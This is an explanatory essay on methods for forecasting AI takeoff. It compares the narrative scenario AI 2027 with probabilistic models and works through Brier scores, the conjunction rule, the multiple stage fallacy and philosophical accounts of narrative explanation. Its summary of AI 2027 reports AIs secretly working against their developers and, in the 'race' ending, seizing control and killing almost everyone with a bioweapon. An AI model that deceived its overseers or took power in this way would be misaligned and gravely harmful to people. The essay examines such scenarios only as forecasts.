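# Narrative Scenarios and Probabilistic Models in Forecasting AI Takeoff

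## Two forms of takeoff forecast and what they are for

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research help build better systems, which then do the research faster. Takeoff could last months if the loop is strong, but it could last decades or stall if something holds the loop back, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026) is a review from the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under human direction. It distinguishes slow takeoff, which outsiders can follow as it happens, from fast takeoff, in which abilities jump ahead of what outsiders can observe. Takeoff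 speed determines how long governments and companies would have to react.

Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so forecasters have no past cases to count. Some write a narrative scenario, a single dated sequence of events in which each leads to the next. Others build a probabilistic model, a set of equations with uncertain inputs that they run many times to get a probability distribution over dates and speeds. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, has published both. Forecasters disagree about whether a scenario adds any knowledge that a model's distribution lacks.

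### Milestones and time horizon

"Human-level" is too vague to put a date on, so the AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones. The plain-language definitions in the table follow the AI Futures Project for coding and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) for the research and expert milestones. The exact tests and the last row come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

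| Milestone | Plain meaning | Exact test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Placed in the present day, with 5% of the company's computing power, it does the coding as fast as the human staff would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | It passes the AC test and, with 1% of the computing power, chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of top researchers |
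| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it can automate 95% of US remote jobs, though not all at once |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It does those jobs at a level above the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional |

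Forecasters usually call the wait for AC or SAR "timelines" and use "takeoff" for what follows, but they measure takeoff from different milestones. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts it from SAR, while the AI Futures Project often quotes the time from AC to ASI. A figure for takeoff speed therefore means little without its start and end points. The forecasts have also changed considerably. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected SAR in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

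Many of these forecasts start from an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times skilled professionals on most of its more than a hundred software tasks and estimates the times for the rest. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long the tasks take humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This is human working time, and GPT-5 is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The figure also does not mean that GPT-5 can do everything a person does in two hours.

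The measure appeals to forecasters because it puts very different models on one scale with a clear trend. According to Sarma and colleagues, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. But in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a forecast of full coding automation depends on how models perform on much longer tasks.

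### A story: AI 2027

The main example of a narrative scenario is *AI 2027*, published on April 3, 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Its dated chapters follow a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025, going month by month once events speed up. In early 2027 OpenBrain comes close to automating all its coding, and China steals the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). AI then improves itself to superintelligence in about a year. Staff find signs that the AI is working against them, and a committee of officials and company representatives votes on whether to continue. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the AIs take control and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company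 changes to a safer design, and its AIs turn out to share human goals. Five research supplements cover computing power, timelines, takeoff, the AIs' goals and security. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, credits them with turning a "cool story" into a contribution to a research debate. *AI 2027* disclaims any recommendation and states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," though 2027 was the team's single most likely year for AI this advanced and their median estimates were later.

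### A distribution: one run of a model

The AI Futures Project's model, which the team has revised since December 2025, uses Monte Carlo simulation, a general method for turning uncertain inputs into probabilities. For each run, the computer draws a value for every uncertain input from a range the forecaster has chosen. These inputs include how fast computing power will grow and how quickly AI will improve at "research taste", the skill of picking experiments and learning from them. The computer keeps those values fixed and simulates progress in small time steps. At each step, the equations convert computing power, human labour and AI labour into research progress, and research progress into more capable AI, which supplies more AI labour for the next step. The computer records the dates when the simulated AI passes the threshold for AC and reaches each later milestone. It repeats this process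 thousands of times, drawing new inputs for each run.

The model's probability of an outcome is the share of runs in which it occurs. If 2,600 out of 10,000 runs go from AC to ASI in under a year, the probability of a takeoff that fast is 26%. Lifland's inputs produced that percentage in December 2025, and Lifland then raised it to 30% by judgement, partly because the model omitted automated hardware research.

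A finite number of runs leaves some random error, which more runs reduce, as MathWorks' *Monte Carlo Simulation of Conditional Mean Models* explains. The standard error of a probability *p* estimated from *M* independent runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*M*). If *p* is 26%, the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points for 100 runs and 0.44 for 10,000. More runs don't correct badly guessed inputs or equations of the wrong form, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its inputs are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

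A single run is a little like a scenario because both are dated sequences in which each state leads to the next. But a run contains only the quantities in the equations. None of the 10,000 runs can include a theft of model weights or a committee vote unless someone has added it to the model.

### Five things a forecast can be good for

People who argue over whether a takeoff forecast is "good" often have different virtues in mind. At least five are worth keeping apart.

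Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many resolved forecasts, but takeoff will happen at most once. Sarma and colleagues conclude that nobody can be calibrated directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at human level across most economically valuable work. The available evidence is a forecaster's record on nearer-term questions, and Sarma and colleagues caution that skill on those questions may not carry over to AGI.

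Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who knows that half of all claims of a certain type come true can give each one 50% and be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell likely claims from unlikely ones. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that come true than to claims that don't.

A forecast can also identify drivers, the causal links or inputs that would substantially change the outcome if they changed. Decision-makers often need to know these more than the overall probability, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance is little help in judging whether a given policy would change that chance. Finding drivers in a model is fairly mechanical, since a forecaster can change one input, hold the others fixed, and see how far the predicted date moves. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*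 (2026) gives the example of an input to the AI Futures Model that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder than the last. Changing this input alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049. METR also doubts that anyone can determine its value, because the time horizon is too loosely defined. A driver in a model may therefore be a real cause in the world, or a sign that the forecast depends too heavily on one weak measurement.

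Forecasts can also turn up possibilities that nobody had considered, and stories seem well suited to this. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that describing the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Sarma and colleagues think narrative methods may be especially useful for anticipating breaks from trend, and point to science fiction, which explored cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed. These examples are suggestive, but Sarma and colleagues do not count the imagined futures that never came, and without that count we can't judge how good fiction is at finding such possibilities.

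The last virtue of a forecast is that it can be checked early. A forecast of superintelligence in 2035 with no predictions for earlier years gives readers no reason to change their minds until 2035, when it may be too late to matter. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues want forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. Scenario writers can allow early checks by filling the early chapters with detail, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) say in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they put a lot of effort into making theirs concrete and falsifiable. Modelers can allow early checks too, if they publish what their model implies for next year as well as the final date it predicts.

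### Scoring probabilities, and the trouble with scoring a story

The usual way to put a number on the first two virtues together is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each claim, take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average over all the claims:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

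where *N* is the number of claims, *pᵢ* the probability given to claim *i*, and *oᵢ* its outcome, 1 or 0. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

In this example, the claims are of the kind AI 2027 contains, but the probabilities are invented. A forecaster gives an 80% chance that a company automates all its coding by some fixed date, a 40% chance that a foreign state steals a leading model's weights by then, and a 10% chance that a committee votes on halting development by then. If the first two events happen and the third does not, the squared errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, which average about 0.14. Most of the penalty comes from the theft, because it happened and the forecaster gave it only a 40% chance.

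With more claims, the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Suppose five of ten claims come true. One forecaster gives 80% to five claims, four of which come true, and 20% to the other five, one of which comes true. The resulting score is 0.16, much better than the 0.25 for answering 50% throughout. A bolder forecaster sorts the claims the same way but gives them 100% and 0%. This forecaster discriminates equally well, but overconfidence worsens the score to 0.20.

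This formula can't score a story, because a story's events have no probabilities attached. Treating each event as a 100% forecast would overstate the authors' confidence. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs have in the story, which were included because the authors had to choose something. Scoring the whole story as a single claim is too lenient, because any detailed story is almost certain to be wrong in some particular. A forecaster who gives the story 0.1% will get a nearly perfect score of 0.000001 when it fails, and would get the same score by giving 0.1% to a far less plausible story that also fails.

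The remaining option is to break the story into separate claims, each with a date, a test and a probability. This takes interpretation, even for dates. The AI Futures Project's *Research* page describes AI 2027 as predicting superintelligence in 2028, while Lifland and Kokotajlo describe the same story as reaching it over the course of 2027. A list of separate claims also drops the links between events, which are much of the reason for telling a story. Forecasters could score some of these links as conditional claims ("if a state steals the weights, the race speeds up"), but only if the condition is met.

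Bare probabilities are far easier to compare. In November 2026, Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo put the probability of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. For illustration, suppose Kokotajlo's figure is 60%. If the explosion happens, Kokotajlo's Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.16 and Erdil's 0.64. If it doesn't, their scores would be 0.36 and 0.04. Either way, a single question is weak evidence about which of them is the better forecaster.

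### The dispute over concreteness

Sarma and colleagues report two views of scenarios like AI 2027 but do not name who holds them. Supporters say a concrete story forces critics to identify the step they find implausible. Sceptics answer that a series of individually plausible steps can be implausible as a whole.

The supporters have a point that a detailed scenario draws more specific criticism. Someone who finds fast takeoff "unrealistic" can leave it at that, but to object to AI 2027 they have to say whether coding automation comes too early, research speeds up too much once it arrives, or governments would step in sooner. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, offers to pay for this kind of criticism on its *About Us* page: $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

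Sceptics worry that a reader who has no objection to any single step may believe the ending without asking how likely all the steps are together. Lifland concedes in the AXRP interview that vague statements are more likely to be true, and says the team accepted less likely ones because it saw value in specific hypotheses.

Both views could be right, because supporters mostly argue that scenarios help identify drivers and can be checked, while sceptics are concerned with calibration. A scenario could help experts locate their disagreement and still leave ordinary readers with badly wrong odds. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves warn that being concrete meant "depicting one of many possible futures".

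## What probability theory says about detailed stories

The sceptics' worry comes from the conjunction rule, which gives the probability that several events all happen. For a story with steps A₁ to Aₙ, the rule is

P(all steps) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier steps)

If a story has eight steps, and each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about a 17% chance of happening (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.168). Adding another step can never raise that probability, but in experiments people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely.

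### When steps depend on each other

The 17% holds however closely the steps are connected, because "80% likely given the ones before" already accounts for the connections. If 80% is instead the chance of each step considered on its own, which is easier to estimate, the story's probability depends on how the steps are related. It is 17% if they are independent, 80% if they all happen or fail together, and possibly zero if they tend to exclude one another.

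When steps share causes, the chance that all of them happen usually lies between the figure for independent steps and the chance of a single step. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is easy, each of the eight steps has a 95% chance, independently of the others, and if it is hard, each has a 35% chance. Any single step still has an 80% chance (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35), but the chance of all eight is about 50%, three times the figure for independent steps. The chance is higher because each step that happens is evidence that research is easy to automate, which makes the later steps more likely. The forecaster should raise the second step from 80% to 88% once the first has happened, and the third to 92% once the first two have.

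Several steps in AI 2027 plausibly share causes in this way. For example, an AI that codes well enough to speed up research is also more worth stealing. Multiplying standalone probabilities would make such a story look less likely than it is.

### Adding up the paths

An outcome can usually come about in more than one way, and its probability is the sum over all the paths that lead to it:

P(outcome) = Σ P(path), over every path that ends in the outcome

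In an example with invented numbers, a foreign state has a 40% chance of stealing a leading model's weights, and superintelligence arrives by 2030 with 60% probability if the theft happens and 50% if it doesn't. The probability that the theft happens and superintelligence arrives by 2030 is 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. The probability that the theft doesn't happen and superintelligence still arrives by 2030 is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so the total probability of superintelligence by 2030 is 54%. Proof that the theft will never happen would refute the story that includes it, but would lower the probability of superintelligence by 2030 only from 54% to 50%.

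The same reasoning applies to the "race" ending of AI 2027, in which the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. Lifland told AXRP that the team considers the outcome "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs are running everything and everyone defers to them, and that the bioweapon is just the mechanism the story specifies. If so, showing that the bioweapon would fail rules out only one of the ways the AIs could bring about that outcome.

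An unlikely story is therefore weak evidence for or against its ending, because it describes only one path there and forecasters still have to estimate all the others. Objections affect the ending's total probability most when they apply to many paths at once. For instance, if AI research barely speeds up after AI automates coding, most routes to a fast takeoff become much less likely, with or without a theft.

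### What a single story can represent

A forecaster with a whole distribution in mind has to decide which story to take from it. The obvious choice is the most likely path, but Lifland called the result of listing the likeliest event at each point "a bit degenerate". Lifland's example was a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. In any given month the best guess is that it won't, so a story built from monthly best guesses contains no strange events at all. Over 60 months, roughly the span of AI 2027, the probabilities are as follows, if the months are independent:

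| Strange events in 60 months | Chance of this number | Chance of any one exact path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 16% |
| One | 30% | 0.5% |
| Two or more | 54% | Under 0.02% |

The quiet path is the most likely one, about 32 times as likely as a path with one strange event in a particular month. But there is an 84% chance that at least one strange event happens, so the most likely path gives a misleading picture of the five years.

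A writer can instead choose a typical path with about two strange events, since the average is 1.8. That makes the amount of strangeness about right, but the writer has to pick particular events and dates, and will probably get them wrong. The writer could also draw a path at random, like a single run of a Monte Carlo model. A set of draws would show readers how much the possible futures vary, but readers couldn't tell whether a single draw came from the far edge of the distribution.

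Which story counts as "most likely" depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an AI ends up with the right goals and a 60% chance that it ends up with the wrong ones, split evenly between six specific wrong goals. On a list of all seven possibilities, the right goals come first with 40%, and each wrong goal has 10%. A writer who uses the same probabilities but first picks the likelier of right and wrong goals, and then a specific goal, will write about an AI with wrong goals.

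According to Lifland, the AI 2027 team mostly started with the big questions, such as whether the AIs are misaligned and how far the government gets involved, chose the answers they thought most likely, and then filled in the details. They never worked out precisely what they were optimising for. Lifland thinks they probably should have included more strange events, though critics could then have objected to each one.

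### Why the most likely date comes before the median

A similar problem affects dates. The wait for a technology can't be shorter than zero but can last for decades, so its distribution usually has a long tail on the late side. A common way to represent this is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal bell curve. If the median wait is *m* and the spread of the logarithm is σ, then

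mode = *m* × e^(−σ²)  and  mean = *m* × e^(σ²/2)

where the mode is the single most likely moment. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2025 has a median wait of 5 years and a σ of 0.8. The median date is the start of 2030. The mode is 5 × e^(−0.64), or about 2.6 years, which falls in August 2027. The mean wait is about 6.9 years, which falls in late 2031.

In this example, 2027 is the most likely calendar year, with about 14% of the probability, against 13% for 2028 and 9% for 2030. But the event has a 74% chance of coming after 2027, so a forecaster who names 2027 as the most likely year can also believe that the event will probably come later.

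Building a timeline out of stages can make the error larger. If four independent stages each have a median of 15 months and the same σ of 0.8, the most likely length of each stage is about 8 months. A writer who uses that length for every stage gets a total of about 2.6 years. But the average total is 6.9 years, and even the most likely total is roughly five, because a long delay in any of the four stages lengthens the whole timeline.

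### The dispute over AI 2027's date

The team began drafting AI 2027 in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. His median moved to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument about timelines that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. The team published in April without changing the story's dates. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, explains that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and that it would have been "annoying to change". Others on the team had later medians, and Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about 80% of the possibilities. This is close to the lognormal example, where the event has a 79% chance of coming later than the mode.

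The date in AI 2027 is a modal estimate, but Kokotajlo and colleagues describe its takeoff speed as roughly their median guess. In the story, AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks during 2027. They think this change could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. When they say they expected things to take longer than in the story, they mainly mean that they expected takeoff to start later, not that they expected it to be slower.

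The distinction between mode and median became an issue in news coverage when the team published new forecasts at the end of 2025. The Guardian, the Independent and others reported that Kokotajlo had delayed the predicted date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, objects that the reports compared the old mode with a different kind of figure from the new forecasts. In several cases, the new figure was the date from a single model run with every input set to its median. This date can differ considerably from the median date across thousands of runs, because the effect of one input depends on the others.

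Compared like for like, the forecasts had still moved later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The newspapers correctly reported a delay but wrongly implied that the team had ever been confident in a 2027 date. The team acknowledged that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently, though it had added a note about them to the scenario on November 22, 2025. Some of the delay was soon reversed. The AI Futures Project reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

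Max Harms predicted this kind of dispute soon after AI 2027 was published. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, he calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". AI 2027 develops its story one period at a time, a method Harms describes as imagining the most plausible next step. Any particular war, terrorist attack, chip tariff or drastic new law is unlikely in a given month, so the story includes none, though some such disruption is likely over several years. Disruptions also tend to cause delay. The scenario reaches superhuman AI in under three years, so a hardware breakthrough could bring that date forward by less than three years, whereas a major war could push it back by a decade.

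Harms put the modal story's loss of human control at the end of 2027 and the median story's around 2030 or 2031. Two forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold, showed a similar gap for AGI, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031. AI 2027 includes some dramatic events, such as the theft of the weights and an insider's leak to the New York Times, but these grow out of the AI race, and the story has few shocks from outside it. Harms thinks adding a few such shocks would make the story more realistic in its weirdness but less realistic in its details, and sees no way to avoid this tradeoff.

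### Ten stages and a very small number

Some sceptics go further and use the conjunction rule to produce a forecast of their own. The best-known attempt for advanced AI comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry for an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. By transformative AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they take as $25 an hour. This includes physical work, so it is a higher bar than TED-AI, and AI could far surpass humans at research without reaching it. They list ten things that must all happen by 2043:

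| Stage | Probability, given the earlier stages | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| A massive increase in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
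| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

The contest's judges had given probabilities of about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own numbers and predict that readers will struggle to get above 10%. Assigning 80% to each of the ten stages gives 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", though they also use the framework to argue that transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100.

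The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* against forecasting an event by splitting it into stages and multiplying their probabilities. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the last two and win, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

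Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably estimated the later stages without imagining how different the race would look if Trump had won the earlier ones. Even forecasters who know to adjust for this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. Yudkowsky adds that people often overlook alternative routes, and that they avoid probabilities near 100%, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by listing more stages. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* describes an alternative route in Silver's case, where Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place. One surprising nomination can't show that 2% was wrong in August 2015, as the entry accepts. The 25% is harder to defend, because by March there was far more evidence.

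Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of these dangers and respond to two of them. They say they kept the stages generic to avoid assuming one particular route. They also say their probabilities are conditional. In a world on course for transformative AGI, they expect chip factories to be built much faster than today, but also more regulation and a greater risk of war.

The order of the stages still causes a problem. If cheap AGI, robots and enough chips all exist by 2043, then no war or depression has prevented them, and the last five stages should be close to certain. Their lower probabilities make sense only if the first five were estimated for a world without such disruptions. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that some stages might make more sense in a different order, but it doesn't work through the alternatives.

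At least one stage may not be necessary. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum page for *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* thinks AI is much worse than humans at learning quickly but will probably be transformative well before it catches up. The commenter also suggests that if physical work is the hard part, AI may automate research first and then use that research to automate physical work.

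If we accept these objections by dropping the learning stage and the five derailment stages and raising the chance of good robots from 60% to 90%, the result is 0.6 × 0.16 × 0.9 × 0.46, or about 4%. That is ten times the original figure but still below the judges' range. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the 16% for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base it on an estimate that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain and would improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years. They are very unsure how much computing AGI would need compared with a brain. Raising this stage to 50% would bring the total to about 12%.

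### The case for writing the stages down

The product of ten stages may be a poor forecast, but readers can find the 16% in the list and argue about it. Jeff Kaufman makes a similar point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016). Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that the estimate did use conditional probabilities, as a footnote explained, but agrees that it is very hard to imagine being properly surprised by the earlier stages, and takes such forecasts less seriously for that reason. An early version of the estimate also had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. Because the categories were written out, a reader could spot the mistake, and Kaufman corrected it.

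Kaufman argues more broadly that someone who guesses at a large, uncertain outcome all at once has little to base the guess on. Writing down the stages makes the forecaster think about each one and helps against the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long things will take. Businesses use the method to estimate what share of people will complete every step to a purchase, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the overall share. But these businesses can usually measure each step, which nobody can do for AGI. Kaufman also notes that two examples of failure are too few to show that the method generally does harm.

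A forecaster who skips the stages and puts transformative AGI by 2043 at 30% by intuition can make the same mistakes, such as overlooking a route or forgetting that one success makes the next more likely, and no one could tell from the number. The stages can also be used to check an overall estimate. If all ten are necessary, an overall probability of 30% requires them to average about 89%, and the judges' range of 10% to 45% requires averages of about 79% to 92%. Anyone who finds those numbers too high for cheap robots or running costs has to lower the total or explain which stages AI developers could do without.

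Listing alternative routes can also mislead, as the title of the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. If ten independent routes lead to an outcome, each with a 10% chance, the outcome is about 65% likely. If all ten depend on the same condition and succeed or fail together, the outcome is only 10% likely. People who defend AI 2027's ending by citing many other routes to it need to say how many of those routes rely on the same fast takeoff.

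## What a sequence of events explains

An improbable story can still teach readers something if it shows how one event would bring about another. Philosophers have long argued over what a sequence of events explains, mostly when discussing history. Some hold that a sequence explains its ending only through the general causal principles that connect the steps, which a writer could state without telling a story. Others think the narrative itself adds to the explanation.

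### Stages that lead to one another

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel calls an explanation "genetic" if it presents something as the final stage of a development. One of his examples is the sale of indulgences, by which the medieval Church released people from punishment for their sins. In 877 the pope promised absolution to crusaders killed in battle. Later popes rewarded anyone who joined a religious war, and then anyone unfit to fight who paid for a soldier. When the crusades declined, the popes needed other ways to raise money and offered a "jubilee" indulgence to pilgrims in Rome. The first jubilee, in 1300, brought in so much money that popes cut the interval between jubilees from 100 years to 50, then 33, then 25.

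A yearbook also lists events in order, but it doesn't explain any of them. Hempel requires each stage to make the next at least reasonably probable, by way of some general principle. Here the principles are psychological, such as the tendency to repeat what has paid off. That tendency helps explain why the popes shortened the interval, but not why they chose 33 years. Nor do the principles account for the crusades or their decline, which the historian simply adds where they matter. In simplified form, Hempel's scheme is:

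stage 1 → explained part of stage 2 + added facts → explained part of stage 3 + added facts → … → outcome

Historians take the added facts from the record, but scenario writers have to choose them. In AI 2027, rivalry between states may make it likely that China tries to steal a leading model's weights, but the scenario has to add that the theft succeeds in early 2027. Readers can dispute the causal links in such a scenario, but the added facts are assumptions that need their own probabilities.

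Hempel's scheme also covers a steel ball bouncing down a board of pins, where each position makes the next more or less probable. A single run of a takeoff model is similar, because the equations generate every stage after the first, whereas a story's author can keep adding facts until the end.

The philosopher William Dray thought that following the steps that led to an event gives an understanding that a general law can't. We may know that oil leaks ruin car engines, but we understand it better once we see that the oil drains away, friction heats the metal, and the parts expand until they lock. Hempel agrees that the longer account explains more, but he attributes this to the laws behind the separate steps, which also explain why leaks generally ruin engines, rather than to storytelling. On Hempel's view, a takeoff scenario explains more than the bare claim that automated coding speeds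 up AI progress only if its intermediate steps rest on principles that hold outside the story.

### Hindsight and turning points

Historians often describe an event in terms of what happened later. "Aristarchus anticipated Copernicus" is true of the ancient Greek astronomer, but nobody could have known it until Copernicus put the sun at the centre many centuries later. The philosopher Arthur Danto called such descriptions "narrative sentences", a term that Velleman (2003) cites in *Narrative Explanation*. Scenario writers can use them only because they decide what happens later. If a real theft of model weights took place, nobody would yet know whether it was a turning point or a minor episode, so calling it a turning point would be a further forecast.

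John Beatty, a philosopher of biology, thinks narratives explain by tracing such turning points. As *Historicity and Explanation* (Ereshefsky and Turner, 2019) describes his view, an outcome is contingent *upon* an earlier event if it depended on that event, and contingent *per se* if something else could have happened instead. A historian shows both by contrasting what happened at each turning point with the alternatives.

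The committee vote in AI 2027 resembles one of Beatty's turning points, since AI 2027 has an ending for each result. But the two endings differ in more than the vote. In the "slowdown" ending, the company also succeeds in building AIs that share human goals, which a vote to slow down would not guarantee. To find out how much the outcome depends on the vote, a forecaster would need the probability of a good outcome after each decision, which a single story per decision doesn't provide.

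Other philosophers don't think narratives have to stress contingency. *In defence of story-telling* (Currie and Sterelny, 2017) defines a narrative as a candidate explanation of one particular causal path. It points out that a historian could tell the story of the First World War's origins to show that war was inevitable. *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are* (Farrell, 2024) also argues that causal properties make narrative explanation distinctive, and that earlier accounts neglected or misidentified these properties.

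### When a story satisfies without explaining

Velleman agrees that stories convey a kind of understanding that other forms don't, but argues that this understanding is emotional. The main example, from Aristotle, is a man who murders Mitys and later dies when a statue of Mitys falls on him. The murder did not cause the fall, but the two events make a good story because the death satisfies the audience's indignation at the murder. For Velleman, events make a story when they arouse feelings in the audience and then resolve them. Such a sequence can begin with fear and end with grief.

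By the end of a story, the audience knows how it feels about the events and can take this for knowing how they came about. In Velleman's words, it "mistakes emotional closure for intellectual closure". People reasonably tend to believe whichever account explains more, but if the explanation is only emotional, this tendency makes them too ready to believe it. The story of Oedipus depends on a chain of very unlikely coincidences, but it seems right to people who know the feeling of being undone by their own efforts. Velleman gives the stories lawyers tell in court as an example of where this mistake could do harm.

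The "race" ending of AI 2027 has a plot like that of Oedipus, since people lose everything through their own efforts to win. The resemblance isn't evidence against the ending, but readers who find it convincing could check whether a plain list of its causal claims would still convince them. AI 2027's research supplements make some of that checking possible. Velleman doesn't deny that stories contain causes. His argument rests on examples rather than experiments, so it can't establish how often readers make this mistake.

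Readers can also see how a story's events fit together without learning why it ended as it did. Velleman, drawing on the philosopher Louis Mink, uses the example of *Treasure Island*, where every major event helps or hinders the search for the treasure. Readers can see this even if the story doesn't explain why the helpful events outweighed the others. Similarly, they can see that a chip shortage slows a race to superintelligence and that a rival's progress speeds it up, but the forecast depends on which effect is larger.

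### One route or many

There are two common ways to explain the First World War. One follows the steps from the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand through the ultimatum and the mobilisations. The other holds that Europe's rival alliances would have turned some crisis into a general war even if the archduke had lived. Philosophers call the first an actual-sequence explanation and the second a robust-process explanation, because the second identifies a process that would have led to the outcome through many different sequences of events. Both could be correct, since the assassination may explain why war came in 1914 while the alliances may explain why a general war was likely at all.

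*In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit, 1992) challenges the common assumption that a more detailed explanation is better, other things being equal. A detailed account gives more information about the history that actually occurred, but a coarser one can show what that history shares with others that would have ended the same way.

The explanation we need depends on exactly what we want to explain. Hempel imagines a copper rod that someone heats and stretches at the same time. Either the heat or the stretching is enough to explain why the rod got longer, but explaining *how much* longer takes both. Lifland's claim that human extinction is "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs run everything is likewise about whether extinction happens, not when or by what means. To defend it, the team needs an argument about what the many routes to extinction have in common.

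*Contingency and History* (Sterelny 2016) compares contrasting cases to explain why some historical paths are much more robust than others. It finds that command-and-control institutions are an important source of contingency, while population-wide processes within fairly stable institutions are a source of robustness. AI development seems to have both. Computing gets cheaper through the choices of many firms and customers, so one firm's withdrawal might change little, but a small committee's vote could redirect a leading company. If Sterelny's finding carries over to AI, forecasters have more reason to trust a trend when predicting computing prices and to write out alternative scenarios when predicting a committee's decisions.

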